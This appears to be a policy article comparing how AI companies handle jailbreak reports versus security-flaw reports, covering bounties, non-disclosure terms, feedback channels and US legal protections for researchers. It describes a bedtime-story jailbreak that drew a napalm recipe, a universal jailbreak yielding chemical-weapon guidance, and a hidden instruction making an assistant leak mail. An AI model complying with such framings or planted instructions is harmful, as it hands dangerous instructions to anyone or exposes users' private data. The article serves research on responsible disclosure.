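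Jailbreak reporters don't all get the same treatment. Anthropic also has an invitation-only bounty for the most dangerous jailbreaks and an open channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, each with its own terms.

| Report to Anthropic | Pay | Publication | Warning other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak like Ben's | Yes, if valid | After written confirmation | Allowed |
| A jailbreak like Ana's, by email | None promised | No terms stated | No terms stated |
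| A universal jailbreak, through the invited bounty | Yes, up to $35,000 | Only with express consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| A cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, through the open channel | None | After agreeing the timing | Allowed |

Ben's side of the line has secrecy rules too. Anthropic asks security researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it gives written permission, and it sets itself no deadline for giving it. OpenAI's first security bounty had a similar rule, but the company aimed to give permission within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In these terms, both companies at least assume that the finder will eventually publish.

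The agreements for invited jailbreak bounties aren't based on that assumption. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)" outside the programme without its consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for its GPT-5.5 biology bounty covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A participant who found that the same jailbreak worked on another company's model might not be allowed to warn that company.

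Ana has signed no such agreement, so she could post her grandmother story online. Developers impose the strictest secrecy on the content reports they take most seriously and set hardly any terms for the ones they take least seriously.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that non-disclosure agreements have spread through ordinary security bounties as well as AI ones, to the annoyance of people who had spent years establishing coordinated disclosure. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when the organisation may not pay.

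### Trying the channels out

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tested the channels that Google offers instead of a bounty. The "thumbs down" button let them label a response as "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but they got no receipt and no way to track the report. They could also report a legal problem by explaining why the content was unlawful in the user's country, though Google warns on that form that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither channel had a place to describe a jailbreak method rather than a particular answer.

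The lack of a field for an explanation matters more than the lack of a receipt. If Ana clicked the button under her napalm recipe, Google would see one bad answer. She couldn't explain that the same story also worked for other forbidden requests, which would make her report valuable. Google defends the button by saying that it records details such as the model version, but those details wouldn't show that the story works for other requests.

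Ben could also reasonably choose the label for harmful actions, since it describes what his assistant did, and never learn that Google has a bounty for leaks like his.

The other test involved xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which excludes model problems from its bounty and directs them to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

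One unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats other reports, and its staff may have fixed the problem without telling him. But he couldn't tell whether they had, or whether they had missed his email and he should try again. A security reporter with a case number is better off, even when the company is slow.

Both authors work in this field and are arguing for reform, and Barton-Cooper was describing his own report. Their article includes no response from Google or SpaceXAI. Anyone can easily repeat the tests of Google's buttons, so they depend less on the authors' judgement than the xAI case does.

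Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits. A record that a developer knew about a dangerous jailbreak could help someone suing it for negligence. This is possible, but a record of an unfixed data leak could be just as damaging, and companies routinely acknowledge those. A simpler explanation is that security teams have had decades to build a system for responding to outsiders, and most safety teams haven't built one yet.

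### When security law doesn't mention forbidden outputs

A reporter may also worry about getting into trouble. Testing a model for forbidden outputs usually breaks the developer's usage rules, and the legal protections for outside testers mostly refer to "security research". The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter Class 4 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers* (2024) cites an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals complained that they lacked the legal protection security researchers have.

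In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Its *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines this research as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". An engineer checking whether a hidden instruction can leak mail fits this definition, but someone checking whether a chatbot will write a napalm recipe may not. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, told reporters in 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

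But Ana probably doesn't need that protection from prosecutors. Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself for federal charges. The department focuses on people who enter a computer, or part of one, that they have no right to use, such as other users' emails. Ana stayed in her own account. A researcher investigating a leak like Ben's is more likely to stray into someone else's data, so the protection is strongest for the researchers who face the most criminal risk.

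The policy protects neither of them completely. It binds federal prosecutors but does not affect civil claims under the Act, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so a company could still sue.

Copyright law raised a similar question in 2024. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers already had one. AI researchers asked for another to cover "trustworthiness" research, such as testing for bias or harmful answers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration supported an exemption modelled on the one for security, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

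The Copyright Office refused, but its reasons were mostly good news for people like Ana. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, found that a model's safeguards don't control access in the sense the law requires. A password system keeps out anyone without a password, whereas a chatbot will answer a nearly unlimited variety of prompts. The system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other, so typing one doesn't bypass an access control. The Register also found that opening a new account after a ban isn't circumvention if the login details are valid, though she said she wasn't approving of the practice.

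The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, despite the refusal, researchers now have a good answer to anyone who threatens to sue them under Section 1201 for using jailbreak prompts. But they still have no exemption for AI research unrelated to security, and the law probably prohibits them from breaking encryption to do it. Someone who broke into an encrypted product to test whether its model discriminates could therefore be at legal risk, while someone who did so to look for a security hole would have an exemption.

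The more immediate danger is losing an account. In one case the Register considered, the image service Midjourney banned a researcher twice after he reported that it reproduced copyrighted material. He opened two more accounts to finish the project. Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. The Register found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him under Section 1201. *Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation* proposes that developers protect good-faith researchers from suspensions as well as lawsuits, and that protection would have helped him more than a copyright exemption.

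### Safe harbours that companies write themselves

A company can fill many of these gaps with its own promise. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't, but those figures don't show how many of the promises cover jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose "vulnerabilities" in accordance with its policy, but the policy excludes jailbreaks. It would be strange for Anthropic to sue Ana after inviting her to write in, but the invitation isn't a legal promise, and she would have to guess whether she could lose her account.

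In January 2026, HackerOne published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026), which customers can adopt alongside its older safe harbour for security research. The statement covers good-faith testing for any "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so a researcher who gets a model to give a forbidden answer wouldn't have to prove that this is a security matter. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report the researcher. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and, if someone else sues the researcher, will help make it known that the research was in good faith.

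The protection applies only if a company adopts it, and only to that company's systems. Since the two safe harbours are separate, a company can adopt the security one without covering people like Ana. The HackerOne listing for Anthropic's older disclosure programme, which the company closed in May (Anthropic, 2026), included the security safe harbour but not the AI one. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond when CyberScoop asked for comment on the new framework.

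### Reasons to treat the two sides differently

Developers have good reason to keep some jailbreaks secret, because a small change may make a dangerous prompt work again even after a fix. The general description that Barton-Cooper and Gleave would publish can also be risky. In a jailbreak like Ana's, the idea is most of the attack, so anyone who reads that a bedtime story got past the filter can write their own.

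This justifies letting the company check an account before it is published, but it is a weaker reason for an agreement that covers every finding and message indefinitely. The public could safely learn how many universal jailbreaks a developer had reported to it and how long it took to fix them, because attackers couldn't use those numbers to write a prompt, even if the numbers might embarrass the developer.

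There is also a strong case against open payment, because proving that a weapons jailbreak works normally requires obtaining the dangerous answer. A researcher can prove a leak like Ben's with invented sales figures in a test mailbox. If a company offered $50,000 for a weapons jailbreak, many people would try, and some of those who didn't win would still end up with part of the instructions. DEF CON participants responded quickly to a similar offer, mass-producing jailbreaks for $50 each.

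Refusing to pay is also risky. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has acknowledged that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels. One compromise is to let anyone report but give extra access only to people the company has vetted. Parsons, whose company Intigriti sells bounty programmes, quotes the British agencies' view that this mixture "may provide the best of both worlds".

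A broad safe harbour could also be abused. When someone asks a model how to make a nerve agent, the developer can't tell whether they are doing research or planning an attack, and a criminal whose account was about to be closed could claim to have been testing. Security programmes partly address this through registration. Anthropic requires its bounty participants to register with a special HackerOne email address and to mark their traffic with their username. It could ask jailbreak researchers to do the same, and keep suspending anyone who hadn't identified themselves beforehand. Ana, who was only curious, wouldn't have registered, but a warning would do her little harm.

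None of these arguments justifies leaving a report unanswered. Sending Ana a receipt and giving her a text box to explain how her method works wouldn't reveal a dangerous prompt or reward anyone for producing one.

### What a merger would change

Some of the reporters' complaints come from the split. Ana gets a button with no room to describe her method because Google built a different channel for her kind of report. She falls outside the usual safe harbour because companies wrote it for the programme that excludes her. With a shared form, she would get the same receipt and case number as Ben. If the company also extended its safe harbour to everyone who used the form, she would be protected too.

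Merging the two processes would leave other complaints unresolved. Microsoft already uses a shared portal but typically pays nothing for content problems. Developers would still want secrecy about weapons jailbreaks, whichever form the finder used, and would still argue with reporters about severity. A merger wouldn't change federal law or make a company fix a problem it had acknowledged, as Anthropic's delay over the Cowork leak shows. It also wouldn't help people who find a problem at one of the 96 companies with no reporting channel.

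A company could also address the first group of complaints while keeping its programmes separate. OpenAI's safety bounty is separate from its security bounty but follows most of the same rules, and Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks gives reporters more freedom than its invited bounty does. Google could send a receipt for reports made through its feedback button and add a box for describing the method, without paying for jailbreaks.

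Merging the forms might even leave Ana worse off. If Anthropic applied its security terms to every report, she would have to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone that her grandmother story worked. That restriction would be pointless for a napalm recipe that people can already find online, so a company that merged its forms would still need different publication rules for different reports.
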